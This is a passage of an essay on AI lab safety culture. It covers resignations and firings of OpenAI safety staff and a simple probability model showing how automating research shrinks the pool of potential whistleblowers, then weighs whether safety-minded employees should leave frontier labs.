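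David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years. He said in an Atlantic essay on October 3 that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He argued that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

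Robinson's criticism is also mostly judgment, and the example he gave, the attack on Hugging Face, was already public. Outsiders would benefit more from knowing how the reports were produced, for instance whether the people who approved them had time to read the evidence.

The two employees who had warned OpenAI's executives revealed much more that outsiders could check, though much less about their general views. The New York Times saw the messages, which contain a specific complaint and answer. They are good evidence that executives knew about the concern before the attack, but they don't show who was choosing the research.

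OpenAI also fired three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October. They said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and worried that it might abandon a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied this and said that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee may consider a conversation with an outside researcher necessary for safety while the company considers it a leak. Either way, colleagues who watched the dispute may have become more cautious about what they share.

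In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. IFP notes that the letter doesn't specifically justify its main claims, including that the labs are close to fully automating their research. But the number of signatures is some evidence that the concern is common among people who can see the work. Several lab heads have since said they support managing the pace of development, though this doesn't commit them to reporting who chooses their experiments.

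### When fewer people know

Automation also reduces the number of potential whistleblowers. If each of $n$ people who know about a problem independently reports it with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 2%, the chance falls quickly as the group shrinks:

| People who know | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|
| 100 | 87% |
| 50 | 64% |
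| 10 | 18% |
| 3 | 6% |

A project that needed 100 engineers a few years ago might now need ten people and several thousand agents. Each of those ten would have to be about nine times as likely to speak up for the overall chance of a report to stay the same. Better legal protection might make people somewhat more willing to report, but probably not nine times more. The agents' transcripts may contain all the evidence, but somebody still has to read them and decide to tell an outsider.

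The 2% is only an illustration, and people don't decide independently. Suppose a lab's culture is equally likely to be tolerant, with each person having a 4% chance of reporting, or so intimidating that nobody reports. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of 100 people reports falls from 87% to 49%. For ten people, it falls only from 18% to 17%. A large staff is therefore a much weaker safeguard if everyone is afraid of the same manager.

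### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who prioritize safety to leave the frontier labs. One argument for leaving is that talented people help a lab move faster, and their presence may reassure the public more than it should. Former staff can also criticize a lab without worrying about their next performance review. Some could join auditors or regulators, who badly need people with their experience.

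The strongest argument for staying at a lab is that people who leave can no longer see what happens there. The share of AI-led research at Anthropic rose so quickly in 2026 that the knowledge of someone who left in February would have been badly outdated by August. Staff can also object to a decision before it takes effect. Even if managers ignore them, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did, their objections leave a record that outsiders may see later.

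The people most likely to leave for safety reasons may also be the most likely to report a problem. In a hypothetical case, 100 people know about a problem. Ten of them care a great deal about safety, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The other 90 each have a chance of about 1.1%. The chance of at least one report is then 87%. If the ten leave before the problem arises, that chance falls to 63%, although the lab has lost only a tenth of its potential witnesses.

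That is a good reason for some safety-minded people to stay, particularly those who can see how the lab makes its largest decisions. It is a weaker reason for someone who knows she would never speak up, or whose work mainly makes the models more capable. Someone who leaves can still report what she knows to a regulator. In California she would be wise to do so before her last day, because SB 53's definition of a covered employee doesn't mention former employees.
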